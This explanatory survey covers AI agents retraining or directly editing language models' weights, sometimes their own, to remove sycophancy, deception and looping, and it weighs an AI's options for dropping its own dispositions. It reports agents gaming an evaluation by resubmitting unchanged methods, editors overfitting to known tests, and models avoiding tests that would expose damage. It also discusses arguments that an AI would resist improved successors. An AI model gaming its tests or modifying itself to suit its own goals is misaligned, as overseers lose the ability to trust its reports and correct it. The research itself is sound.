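### Training a small model to resist pressure

In the deception runs, an agent designs training to stop Gemma-2-2B from going along with falsehoods. Asked plainly, the model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but it may agree that it is Sydney if the user offers a $200 tip for an answer they like or supplies a document that names Sydney. The obvious remedy, training the model to ignore anything added to the question, could also teach it to ignore requests to answer in a certain format.

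The winning method starts by recording the model's own answers to plain questions. It then builds 2,000 to 2,600 training examples, including:

- questions with pressure added, paired with the answer the model gave without it;
- passages containing a false statement, which the model has to correct;
- the same passages with a true statement, which it has to accept;
- questions with a harmless formatting instruction, which it has to obey.

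The true and false passages are otherwise identical, so a model that contradicted every passage would be wrong on half of them. To fit both, the model has to respond to whether the statement is true. The agent also restricted training to small adapters on the attention blocks, because earlier research had located factual recall in the MLPs. Apart from this rough division, the method uses no knowledge of where the network stores its tendency to deceive, so any precision comes from the contrast between the examples.

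The retraining also lowered the model's score on following instructions by roughly 10 points, even though the agent had included the formatting examples to prevent this. Without them, the loss might have been larger.

The improvement was also smaller in open conversation. Petri, an automated audit, has one AI model invent scenarios that tempt the target to misbehave, and then scores the worst behaviour from 1 (best) to 10. In three-turn conversations, the deception score fell from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to the best possible score. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking did just as well, at 5.4. The prompt injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way.

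### Withheld tests, larger models and human ideas

For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never been told about. The methods selected for the Petri audit also improved on the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

This seems to depend on training against several tests at once. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave each of three teams a single benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods produced almost no average change on the three others. On two of the benchmarks, the highest scores came from models that refused far more harmless requests. An AI that checked its retraining with only one test of flattery could easily improve on that test without flattering people less in other situations.

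Anthropic reports that the methods work on models 4.5 or 4.7 times as large. The 4.5 figure is for deception, where the larger model was Gemma-2-9B. The 4.7 figure is the maximum across all ten failures and comes from power seeking, where the researchers moved from a Llama model with 3 billion weights to a Phi model with 14 billion. In each case they trained the larger model afresh with the same method. The method therefore transferred, but the two models may store the behaviour differently.

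For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the average human idea closed 20%. However, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, and both relied on training the model towards its own honest answers. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents made about 150 attempts per failure, so the results are better evidence that repeated testing helps than that the agents have better ideas.

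### What else the retraining changed

The detailed results do not support the claim in Anthropic's summary that the agents improved the target benchmarks without degrading the models' capabilities. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected a method only if a score fell by more than chance could explain. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a method could lose up to about 11 to 13 points on a test and still pass.

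Knowledge scores held up well, but instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them. Mathematics fell by 10 points in the model trained against reward hacking. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but if training had no effect, instruction-following would fall in all ten cases only about once in 1,000 times. The true probability is somewhat higher because all ten comparisons use the same questions and some share a target model. A more cautiously worded version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

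In longer runs on larger models, some retrained versions also refused harmless requests more often. Twelve agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B against ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, including deception and sycophancy. The best accepted version closed 21.6% of the room for improvement on a combined measure. Another version closed 48.0% and did better on nine of the ten behaviours, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often. Every version that scored between these two failed for the same reason. In a matching run on a 72-billion-weight Qwen model, all 12 rejected versions that outscored the best accepted one also failed for this reason.

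The main trade-off was between safety as a whole and willingness to help, as we would expect if the two share directions in the network. The ten behaviours conflicted less with one another. About a third of the versions of GLM-4-32B improved on all ten, although 135 of 340 became more willing to give harmful help.

Chen and colleagues note further limits. The ten failures are narrow and already have benchmarks, whereas the agents would have no benchmark to guide them on a new or rare failure. The ability tests leave out most of what a model can do. The researchers also did not check whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The study has no relearning test, so it cannot show whether the agents removed these behaviours or suppressed them.

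### A3 and the cost of forgetting

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that had less freedom in how it trained the model but had to do more to find the problem. Starting from a single example of bad behaviour, one agent guesses what kinds of prompt trigger it, generates harmful prompts and harmless counterparts for each guess, and uses the results to make better guesses. A second agent then fine-tunes the model on a mixture of these prompts and ordinary training data, adjusting the proportions after each attempt.

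The harmless prompts help separate the target behaviour from related ones. In the sycophancy data, the user sometimes disputes a correct answer and sometimes a wrong one. The model has to keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second, so it cannot succeed by becoming stubborn.

On Qwen-2.5-7B, A3 reduced sycophancy on an outside benchmark from 68.0% to 42.0%, while accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge, fell only slightly, from 52.9% to 52.4%. Llama-3.1-8B was much easier to damage. A fixed data mixture with the settings used for Qwen cut its MMLU-Pro score from 46% to 12%. To avoid this, the agent devoted 85% of the training budget to ordinary data, and sycophantic failures then fell by only a little over 2 points. How hard it is to remove sycophancy without harming other abilities evidently depends a great deal on the model. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing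 safety examples into general post-training instead of adding them afterwards, which is not possible for a model whose post-training is already finished.

### The selective generalisation trade-off

A 2025 study of "selective generalisation" compared seven methods for letting a model learn a skill from its training data without also picking up a bad disposition. It found a consistent trade-off between capability and alignment.

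In one experiment, researchers trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, a user asked the model to confirm a proposed answer, which was always correct. The model got better at this task and at related arithmetic, but it also began to confirm wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine. In the other experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had to learn to give bad medical advice without behaving badly elsewhere.

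The researchers allowed themselves only a small set of good examples, less than a quarter of the training data. For the mathematics model, these showed an assistant rejecting false claims about capital cities. Simply mixing in the good examples did not prevent the bad disposition, and giving them enough weight to do so harmed the skill. The most effective method minimised

L = L_task + β · KL(p_new ‖ p_old)

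L_task is the ordinary training error. The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities on the good examples' prompts have moved from the original model's, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Adding the penalty gave a better balance than more elaborate methods but did not remove the trade-off. Results in the mathematics experiment also varied widely between runs.

### Reconciling the results

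In selective generalisation, a model learns the skill and the bad disposition from the same data, so keeping it close to the original model protects its character but interferes with learning. The Claude agents, by contrast, had no new skill to teach, so they could keep the model near its original behaviour on ordinary prompts and train only against the unwanted behaviour. This makes it easier to remove that behaviour without changing others.

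The agents could also write training examples for the exact failure and try again after seeing the score, while the 2025 researchers deliberately used examples that covered the problem poorly. When the researchers varied these examples, only ones about common divisors stopped the model from flattering users on that topic.

Even so, much of the disagreement may come from how each study reports its results. The 2025 comparison plotted capability against alignment, so any trade-off between them was visible. Chen and colleagues set a minimum capability and reported the safest model above it, which leaves out any capability losses that stayed above the minimum. The falls in instruction-following and the rejected versions of GLM-4-32B suggest that their agents faced a trade-off too. Nobody has yet tested such agents on the 2025 tasks, which would be the most direct way to find out how much better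 they can do.

Both studies found that the form of training mattered. When Chen and colleagues limited the agents to ordinary fine-tuning on sycophancy, the best method closed 6.0% of the headroom, even though one run let the agent use any data it could build. Allowing a KL term raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. These figures come from single runs on one small model.

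The winning unrestricted method also combines retraining with direct editing. The agent used a direction in the activations to steer a copy of the model away from sycophancy, then used gradient descent to train the original to match that copy without steering.

### From another model to oneself

These experiments show that a teacher model can direct a student model's retraining without understanding the student's weights. The teacher does not have to be stronger than the student. About 74% of the 1,601 proposed methods trained the student partly on its own outputs, which an AI retraining itself could also produce.

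In the case closest to self-change, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet found a set of about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers used Petri both to select the best set and to report its score, so the result may overstate how well Sonnet's examples worked.

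In all of this work, people decided what counted as a failure. The Opus agents also received a definition and a set of benchmarks, and even A3 began with an example that someone had judged bad. An AI rejecting one of its own dispositions would have to supply the definition, benchmarks and examples itself, and the disposition could influence its choices. A sycophantic model might write a test of sycophancy that it already passes.

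Independent scoring also guarded against cheating. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. An AI that ran its own tests could cheat in the same way by repeating a noisy test until it passed.

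## Language models that edit their own weights

In November 2026, several research teams reported experiments in which a language model changed a network's weights by reasoning about them, without gradients or further training. In some of them, the model edited itself. The edits usually targeted a tendency to keep reasoning, often in endless repetition, until no space was left for an answer. Because this tendency is a disposition, the experiments are the most direct evidence on whether a model can remove one of its own dispositions. The reports are all preprints, except for the blog post that prompted the others.

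### One direction in a looping model

In their post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it to identify, repair or write them, a method they call weight-space programming. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) recounts how Astra, in a single reply and without running any code, wrote a network of 20,486 weights that scored 517 at a version of the game Breakout. A network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of training.

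The study used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that reasons before it answers. On 93% of the competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, the model reached the 32,768-token limit before it finished writing. Astra could inspect the weights and run up to 50 forward passes, each on a batch of practice problems. Astra traced the model's looping to one direction that the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 write into the residual stream, and subtracted that direction from 64 columns of each MLP's output matrix. The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model, and raised the MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1%.

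Astra could not improve Gemma 3 270M, another small model, which rarely loops. Gemma's score stayed between 6.8% and 7.7%. The edit to Qwen therefore seems to have helped by reducing looping rather than by teaching the model any mathematics.

### Several ways to stop the same loop

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor and fixed the grading rules in advance. Claude also received average activations from the practice runs, but the original post does not mention giving these to the editor. The table shows the edits made with the largest budget. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

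| Measure | Unedited model (Takehi; Kundu) | Astra's edit | Claude's edit | Claude's temperature change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9%; 6.7% | 48.1% | 58.1% | 20.9% |
| GSM8K | 13.8%; 11.6% | 67.1% | 68.2% | 39.4% |
| IFEval | 21.0%; 22.2% | 62.3% | 54.2% | 52.2% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the limit | 93.0%; 93.3% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 79.0% |

Claude edited the output end of the network rather than the loop direction. One part of its edit multiplied the final score z of every possible next token by a constant s. A model picks each token with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where the temperature T controls how random the choice is, so multiplying z by s has the same effect as changing the temperature from T to T/s. With T = 0.6 and s = 0.68, the effective temperature is 0.88. Anyone running the model could have made nearly the same change by raising its temperature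 setting. The scaling alone produced about 28% of the gain on MATH-500 and nearly all of the gain on IFEval.

The other part lowered the scores of "Wait", which nearly every loop repeated, and raised the score of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Together the two parts changed only 6,144 weights. When Hu and colleagues barred edits to the final normalisation, the token embeddings and the output layer, Astra still found large gains in mathematics, so edits other than rescaling the output can also work.

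The gradient-based edit in *A Bias in Disguise* stops the looping in yet another way, by adding a nearly constant vector in the first three layers. It hardly changes how strongly the activations point along Astra's direction. As a side effect, Astra's edit raised the number of programming problems on which the model finished its reasoning from 61 to 105, while the gradient-based edit lowered it below 61.

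A loop probably continues only while each repetition leads to the next, so a disturbance at almost any point can break it. That would make looping an unusually easy disposition to remove. Claude's edits reduced the share of MATH-500 answers that ended in repetition from 89.7% to between 1.4% and 7.1%. They weakened the broader tendency not to finish but did not remove it, since 29% to 39% of answers still hit the limit, now with long reasoning that did not repeat.

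### A session of self-rewriting

In all of these experiments, a strong model or a training procedure edited a weak model. Fan and colleagues had their 27-billion-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, edit itself, which they call self-rewriting. A session runs as follows:

1. The model answers 256 practice problems and receives its graded answers.
2. At each turn it either writes Python code that reads or changes the weights, or uses one of its 20 forward passes.
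3. A forward pass can generate answers to practice problems or return the hidden states for texts the model chooses.
4. The model writes an edit, often with a ready-made function for the projection edit, and tests it against the unedited weights.
5. It revises or drops the edit, and finally submits one or none.

The software blocks gradients and rejects changes to the embeddings, the final normalisation and the output layer, so the model could not use Claude's method. The model reasons with weights that stay fixed throughout the session, so it edits a copy of itself and never has to reason with a half-finished edit.

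The tests in step 4 are paired. The edited and unedited models answer the same problems with the same random seeds, which makes their random choices as similar as possible. If each model gives n answers to each of m problems, the estimated effect of the edit is

δ = (1/m) Σᵢ dᵢ, where dᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (g¹ᵢⱼ − g⁰ᵢⱼ)

Here g¹ᵢⱼ is 1 if the edited model's j-th answer to problem i is right and 0 otherwise, and g⁰ᵢⱼ is defined the same way for the unedited model. If the unedited model solves a problem once in three attempts and the edited one twice, that problem contributes 1/3. The model also receives a standard error based on how much dᵢ varies between problems. Pairing keeps problem difficulty from distorting the comparison, but some chance remains because the same weights and seed can produce different answers on another run.

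In its first session, the model found that its hidden states during one loop repeated almost exactly every 32 tokens. It took the difference between looping and finished states as the direction of the loop and removed half of that direction from ten matrices. The model withdrew the edit because it helped on ten looping problems the model had picked but made almost no difference on a broader set of thirty.

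The next session capped answers at 4,096 tokens, so tests took less compute. The model first edited layers 56 and 48, because finished and unfinished answers differed most in the late layers. Most of those edits lowered its accuracy. Removing 5% of a similar direction at layer 8 raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. The direction that best separates two kinds of answer may also carry information the model needs. In Kundu's study, Claude considered a similar edit and rejected it because the difference also reflected ordinary reasoning and how hard the problem was.

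### Three submitted edits in eight sessions

Fan and colleagues then added a check. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested it once on 256 reserved problems and told the model the result. In eight sessions under this rule, the model withdrew five times. Three of those sessions ended with no edit worth keeping, and in the other two the check showed a gain of only 0.2 points. It submitted these three edits, which the researchers tested on 490 unseen problems with eight answers each:

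| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Gain on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise a forgetting control by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | Subtract five times the projection on one direction in layer 63 | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | Raise the same forgetting control by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The forgetting control is a number in each linear-attention layer, which keeps a running summary of the text and gradually discards older information. The 6.6-point gain took the model from 57.2% to 63.8%. This is far too large to be the best chance result from eight edits with no real effect, and the gain in session 2 is also statistically significant. However, if withdrawn edits count as no change, the average gain per session was about 1.4 points.

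The edit in session 2 subtracts five times the projection, so a = 5 in the projection formula from the first section. This multiplies the component along the direction by 1 − 5 = −4, so the component changes sign and becomes four times as strong rather than being deleted.

Fan and colleagues also claim that the model keeps improving, since each submitted edit did better than the one before. But every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one, and three unrelated results would rise in order one time in six by chance. The check also did not reliably distinguish the edits, giving the same result for the weakest and the strongest. It used a shorter answer limit than the final test, which may explain part of the mismatch between the two.

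The edit in session 8 reduced the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6% to 26.1%, which could account for most of the gain in accuracy. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers ended in a loop, so most of the unfinished answers were too long rather than repeating endlessly. The large model somewhat weakened its mild tendency to leave answers unfinished, while the small Qwen model lost most of a severe one.

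### The failures of the smaller models

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three models from one family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. About 90% of the 2B model's code failed, and it made no edit. At one point it described itself as a text model without weights to change. The 4B model ran 17 paired tests, and the edited version solved no problems in any of them. It kept adding changes until it had altered 240 tensors (named blocks of weights), then withdrew them all. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so the tests could not reveal a loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

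Fan and colleagues conclude that self-rewriting emerges with scale. The evidence is thin, because each smaller model had only one session on its own weights. The 27B model also withdrew its edit when it had the same answer limit as the smaller models, and succeeded only when tests required fewer resources. The models differed most clearly in how they used evidence. The smaller ones mostly tried random changes, and two of them ignored or avoided the tests that would have exposed the damage.

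### Repairing a damaged copy

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave each undamaged model a damaged copy of itself to repair. They had again applied noise to eight rows of one MLP output matrix, at the strongest level from the test described in the first section, and they told the model only that some values were corrupt. Only the 27B model succeeded. It calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the median in each matrix and found a ratio of 1,397 in layer 30, while no other matrix exceeded about 162. It then clipped every weight in that matrix to at most 15 times the median.

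Besides changing the damaged matrix, the model clipped 19 healthy ones because it wrongly concluded that the damage was widespread. Its full repair raised accuracy on 200 unseen problems from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original model. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%. The unnecessary changes therefore lowered accuracy by 22 points, even though the whole edit covered only 0.013% of the weights in the edited matrices.

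The repair also worked on images, though the model had not used any to find it. Across six image benchmarks, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original. The repaired rows were still essentially random and about ten times their original size, so the model had not recovered the lost weights. This was milder than noise the network had tolerated in the earlier test.

### A small model helped by luck

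*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a more literal kind of self-editing on Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model sees a list of 318 tensors, picks one or two, and receives summary statistics and up to 64 of their values. It can then multiply, shift, zero or otherwise change a block of numbers. A fixed program applies the edit to a copy and keeps it only if the copy solves more practice questions across two batches combined and does no worse on either. The new weights then replace the old ones both for solving problems and for proposing the next edit.

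Ling and colleagues ran many searches and chose the best models by their scores on separate validation questions. In one version of the experiment, the list of tensors was in random order. In the other, it was in layer order, and the program used larger batches of questions.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.8% | 7.0% |
| Best single random edit | 22.3% | 14.0% |
| Random search, shuffled list | 32.8% | 13.6% |
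| Self-editing, shuffled list | 31.9% | 17.3% |
| Self-editing, list in layer order | 61.0% | 24.2% |
| Self-editing, continued from the shuffled runs | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| Astra's direction edit, tested again | 66.9% | 49.5% |

Some of the edits changed very few numbers. The model that scored 24.2% on MATH-500 differed from the original in 16 numbers, which set how quickly the first layer forgets. Changing 32 numbers in that layer gave a score of 59.9% on GSM8K. Almost every newly correct answer was one the original model had never finished.

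The editor showed little ability to explain why its edits worked. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or rescaled a whole tensor, which the prompt forbade. The edit behind the 61.0% score multiplied one tensor by −1.979, a number the model had just read as the average of another. The model said that someone had multiplied the weights by this number by mistake and that the edit would undo it. But undoing a multiplication requires dividing, and the edit multiplied again. The model's entire explanation for another edit was a sentence about the price of a chair, copied from a practice answer.

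The model's choice of layer depended on the order of the list. When the list was ordered, 62% of valid edits fell in the first layer, compared with 2.9% when it was shuffled. The first layer happens to contain a setting that strongly affects looping, so the ordered list led the model to a good target.

These results also come from the best runs. Six ordinary runs per benchmark, chosen before the search began, gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500 with the ordered list. The model did not get better at editing as the runs continued. It did about as well when the original weights proposed every edit, so having each edited model edit itself again brought no clear benefit.

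### Understanding, search and selection

A better score after self-editing can come from knowing what to change, from trying many changes, or from a good rule for keeping the successful ones. In the experiments by Ling and colleagues, the rule accounted for much of the improvement. Random search matched the model on GSM8K when both used the shuffled list. On MATH-500, random search found no improvement with the same budget and still did worse than the model with about 70% more. The model's proposals were therefore somewhat better than chance. Nobody has yet run random search with the ordered list, so the comparison does not cover the 62.2% result.

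An edit is stronger evidence of understanding when the editor computes it from something it has measured. Astra's direction edit scored far above any random edit on MATH-500. Its simpler edit, which set 256 columns of one matrix to zero, scored about the same as the best random ones. The 27B model's repair also relied on a correct diagnosis, but finding one weight 1,397 times the median requires only a simple statistic, not a theory of how the network computes.

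The model's best edit to itself, which added 0.5 to one setting in all 48 linear-attention layers, is harder to judge. The model explained that faster forgetting would keep long reasoning from getting stuck. This is plausible, and the best edits by the 0.8B model changed forgetting rates too. But trial and error could also find a change like this, and Fan and colleagues report no comparison with random search.

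An editor can also succeed by replacing the learned mechanism without understanding it. In another of Kundu's tests, Claude had to fix a small network that made a simulated spacecraft hover but never land. Claude disconnected the trained units and wrote in a landing program it remembered from a software library, which raised the success rate from 0% to 85.6%. This works for a network with one task, but a language model that replaced its own learned units would lose everything else those units did.

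### Tests after the edits

Few of the researchers looked for changes outside mathematics:

| Edit | What the researchers tested afterwards |
|---|---|
| Astra's and Claude's edits to the 0.8B model | Mathematics and instruction-following |
| The 27B model's edits to itself | Mathematics |
| The 27B model's repair of its copy | Mathematics and six image benchmarks |
| The 0.8B model's edits to itself | Mathematics |

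None of these tests measures refusals, flattery, honesty or tone. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that self-editing may introduce behaviours that a mathematics benchmark does not measure. Fan and colleagues recommend checking every self-edited model for safety and having a person approve it before use, but they report no such check on their own models. Neither team reports retraining an edited model to see whether the original behaviour returns.

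There are reasons to expect side effects. The edit in session 8 makes 48 of the 64 layers forget faster, which might weaken the model's memory for the beginning of a long document. Claude's edit makes every word choice more random and discourages "Wait", a word that a model may use when it reconsiders a mistake. After this edit, the share of finished MATH-500 answers that were correct fell from 100% to 85.3%. This drop doesn't prove that the model reasons less carefully, because it now also finishes harder problems.

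Even within mathematics, the gain of 6.6 points includes both improvements and losses. The edited 27B model got 439 answers right that the original got wrong, and 182 wrong that the original got right. Some answers would have changed without any edit, so the figure of 182 overstates the damage. An AI trying to change only one thing would still need to know what those 182 answers had in common.

An editor may also focus on the tests it knows about. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), strong models edited the weights of weaker ones to teach them tasks. The edits carried over to other wordings of a task only when the editor expected those wordings to count towards its score. The editors made larger changes to the larger models, and only the large changes did damage.

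### Why a value would be harder

A model that fails to finish an answer loses a mark, so a mathematics score also measures its disposition to finish. Flattery has no answer key, so an edit meant to reduce it might look successful when it has made the model curt. An editor may not always need labels. In the study of taught tasks, an editor wrote its own training signal from only a description of the task and unlabelled examples. The edited model reached 93% accuracy, compared with 94% when the editor had labels. But someone still had to describe the task, and the researchers knew the right answers when they judged the result.

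The damaged copy was easier still. Its fault was designed to have a single cause, in one matrix, and the weights there stood out from all the others. Ordinary training adjusts many weights slightly and may not leave such an obvious mark, but a trained disposition can still leave detectable traces in the weights. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of small Gemma models, one honest and one sycophantic in each pair, and Claude identified the sycophantic one from the weights in all six attempts. Guessing would get all six right one time in 64 if the attempts were independent, or one time in eight if repeated attempts on the same pair always gave the same answer. Astra had failed all four of its attempts at a similar task when it could see only the weights. Claude had the honest model from the same pair to compare with each time, and it did not have to edit the sycophancy out.

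Researchers chose the goal, and there is no evidence that a model values looping or would resist its removal. Looping also barely affected the editing. The 0.8B model proposed its edits with reasoning switched off, a mode in which it never hit the limit in Kundu's checks. The 27B model repaired its damaged copy while running on undamaged weights. A model trying to remove its own tendency to flatter would still have that tendency while choosing its edits.

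## The options of an AI that rejects one of its dispositions

An AI rejects one of its dispositions when it judges the disposition bad and would change it if it could. Probably no current model does this. When Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares asked ChatGPT in 2025 how it would like to be different, it answered that it would like to remember earlier conversations better. They give this answer little weight in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because a language model will also report that it is hungry. A later AI might still face a dilemma over such a disposition.

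### The dilemma and its premises

The claim that such an AI must keep its disposition or accept wider damage rests on three premises:

1. The disposition is entangled with something else, such as tact or a skill.
2. No method available to the AI removes the disposition and leaves that other thing intact.
3. The AI values what the removal would damage.

If all three are true, removing the disposition will damage something the AI values. Removing it may still be the better choice, because the damage may be small and the disposition harmful. The AI may also be able to stop the disposition from affecting its behaviour without removing anything from its weights.

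The AI can also weaken the disposition without removing it entirely. In the projection edit from the first section, the damage to a neighbouring feature is proportional to the share of the target removed. A partial edit therefore does just as much damage for each unit of the target it removes, but the AI can limit the total by stopping once the disposition is too weak to matter. Some side effects are also welcome. In one case, removing one backdoor from a model removed others too.

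The premise about methods may be true only for now. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that current AIs understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons. They expect this to change if AIs keep getting smarter. A later AI might learn to edit its weights or work out how to build an AI that is easier to understand.

The model that Fan and colleagues studied improved its own accuracy with only a partial understanding of what it was changing, so editing does not always require full understanding. A more serious objection is that even full understanding might not let an AI remove one disposition without affecting others. An AI that understood its weights perfectly might find that its flattery and its tact share most of their machinery. It would then know exactly how much tact it would lose by removing the flattery, but it could not avoid the loss.

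### Five options

An AI that keeps the disposition accepts any harm the disposition continues to cause. This can be reasonable if the AI expects better editing methods soon, because it can still make the edit later, whereas abilities lost in an edit now may be hard to recover. But while the AI waits, models trained on its outputs may pick up the disposition, and further training may give the AI new abilities that depend on it.

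Editing the weights directly takes little computation once the AI knows what to change. The edit can still fail if the disposition is encoded redundantly, or damage something else that is entangled with it.

Retraining does not require the AI to know where the disposition is stored, but the AI may have to supply its own definition and examples. The behaviour may also come back during later training.

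The AI can also leave its weights unchanged and counteract the disposition with a standing instruction, a memory file or steering. In an experiment in *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026), a few lines of text substantially changed how GPT-4.1 mini gave advice on five workplace decisions, such as whether to release an urgent software fix. When its self-description called for quick, decisive answers with few caveats, its score for that manner rose from 2.0 to 7.0. However, an instruction works only while it is in the prompt, and Tallam notes that instructions do not usually override deeply trained priorities.

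An AI that can rewrite its own instructions may weaken them. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), agents worked from different statements of values, such as openness or conservation. When they could revise these statements at every step, the differences in their performance shrank to about a third of their size. This suggests that an instruction meant to hold an AI far from its usual behaviour may need protection from the AI's own edits.

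Finally, the AI could build a successor without the disposition, perhaps with removable modules from the start. This probably takes the most work of the five options, because the successor has to learn everything else again. The successor can still inherit the disposition from training data that the AI wrote, or lack something the AI wanted to pass on. The original AI would also keep its disposition, so a successor solves its problem only if it cares about what AI systems do from then on and not about its own character.

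### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose an AI is deciding whether to keep a disposition or retrain it away. The numbers here are invented. Keeping the disposition would cause 100 units of harm over the AI's remaining period of use. Retraining has a one in two chance of removing it. Whether or not it succeeds, retraining has a one in five chance of causing 500 units of harm and otherwise causes negligible harm, so the expected harm from this damage is 100 units.

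If the AI retrained itself without tests, it would expect to lose 100 units to damage and another 50 because the disposition survives half the time. That total of 150 is more than it would expect to lose by keeping the disposition.

Now suppose the AI retrains a copy and spends 10 units on testing it. The tests always show whether the disposition has gone, and they catch a share k of the serious damage. The AI adopts the copy if it passes and otherwise keeps its old weights. If p is the chance that retraining succeeds, the expected cost is

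10 + 100(1 − p) + p·[0.2·k·100 + 0.2·(1 − k)·500] = 110 − 80·p·k

With p = 0.5, this gives:

| Share of serious damage that the tests catch | Expected cost of retraining |
|---|---|
| 0% | 110 |
| 20% | 102 |
| 65% | 84 |
| 100% | 70 |

Retraining is better than keeping the disposition once the tests catch more than 25% of the serious damage. A higher chance of success, p, helps only in proportion to k, the share of that damage the tests catch. If they catch none, retraining is not worthwhile even if it is certain to succeed. The cost of testing matters less, since with tests that catch 65% of the damage, the AI could spend up to 26 units on them before keeping the disposition became the better choice.

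The forecaster built by Ong and colleagues caught about 20% of large side effects with a short list of flagged pairs and about 65% with a long one. These shares correspond to two rows of the table, so the length of the list could reverse the decision.

Adding another option raises the standard that retraining must meet. An instruction that prevented a fifth of the disposition's harm but itself added 5 units to the total would bring that total to 85. Retraining would then be the better option only if the tests caught more than 62.5% of the serious damage.

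Trying again after a failure makes the AI more likely to end up with a version that passes its tests, but it does not make that version safer. If the tests catch 20% of the serious damage, one in six passing versions will be seriously damaged, however many the AI has tried.

### The fear of an improved version

The worst damage an AI could do to itself might be an unplanned change in its goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI has reason to fear an improved version of itself for the same reasons that people fear AI smarter than they are. The new version may want something different, and it would be better at getting it. (Salib says that "fear" can be a metaphor here, for an AI that acts as if it had such reasons.)

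In his example, developers train an AI with a reward for making paper clips. During training, the AI comes to value bending metal, because bending usually earned the reward. The AI then trains a more capable version of itself with the same reward. The new version discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. It makes more paper clips, but the first AI sees it as a failure and a dangerous rival.

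The first AI cannot simply copy its liking for bending metal into the new version, because training has spread that goal over billions of parameters in a form that nobody can read. The AI would run the same risk by retraining itself as by building a separate successor. Exact copies would start with the same goals but could still become competitors. If the AI wants to maximise the metal that it bends itself, a copy will want to maximise the metal that the copy bends, so both will want the same metal.

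Salib also argues that recognising this danger is easier than improving an AI, and that improving an AI is easier than aligning it (making it reliably pursue the intended goals). If so, an AI would see the danger before it could avoid it. He predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were left to AIs.

Only part of this argument applies to an AI that wants to lose one disposition. Any retraining could accidentally change its goals. But the new version would threaten it as a superior rival only if that version were also more capable, and the AI could aim for a version that is no more capable.

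The best reply to Salib is that an AI can take small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that each AI would have to align only a slightly more capable successor, and that it might find the successor's mind easier to interpret than a person would. A comment on *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* adds that two minds produced by machine learning are probably more like each other than like a human mind. However, even if each version accepts the next, the changes could add up to a version that the first would have rejected. An AI could also improve its hardware. Salib accepts that this is less risky, but he thinks a large enough increase in speed could itself produce new goals.

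### Values that grow back

An AI with a memory might remove a disposition and then rebuild it through ordinary thinking. In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel imagines deleting the explicit statement of one of a mind's values, such as a line in a prompt. He argues that nothing would bring the value back in most present AI systems. But a person's honesty would probably return, because it also exists in habits, memories and relationships.

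Goertzel says that a system stores a goal if a sentence somewhere in it expresses the goal, and possesses the goal if the rest of the mind would regenerate it after damage. He proposes to measure possession on a copy of the system. An experimenter would delete the goal's statement, erase supporting memories or cut the goal's links to action, and then record how long the goal took to recover. A single number, which rises with damage and falls with repair, tracks how far the system is from holding the goal securely.

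His essay leaves out the equations, but a simple version shows how small changes can add up. Suppose each change raises the number by c, and the repair that follows removes a share q of the total. After many changes, the number settles at

c·(1 − q)/q

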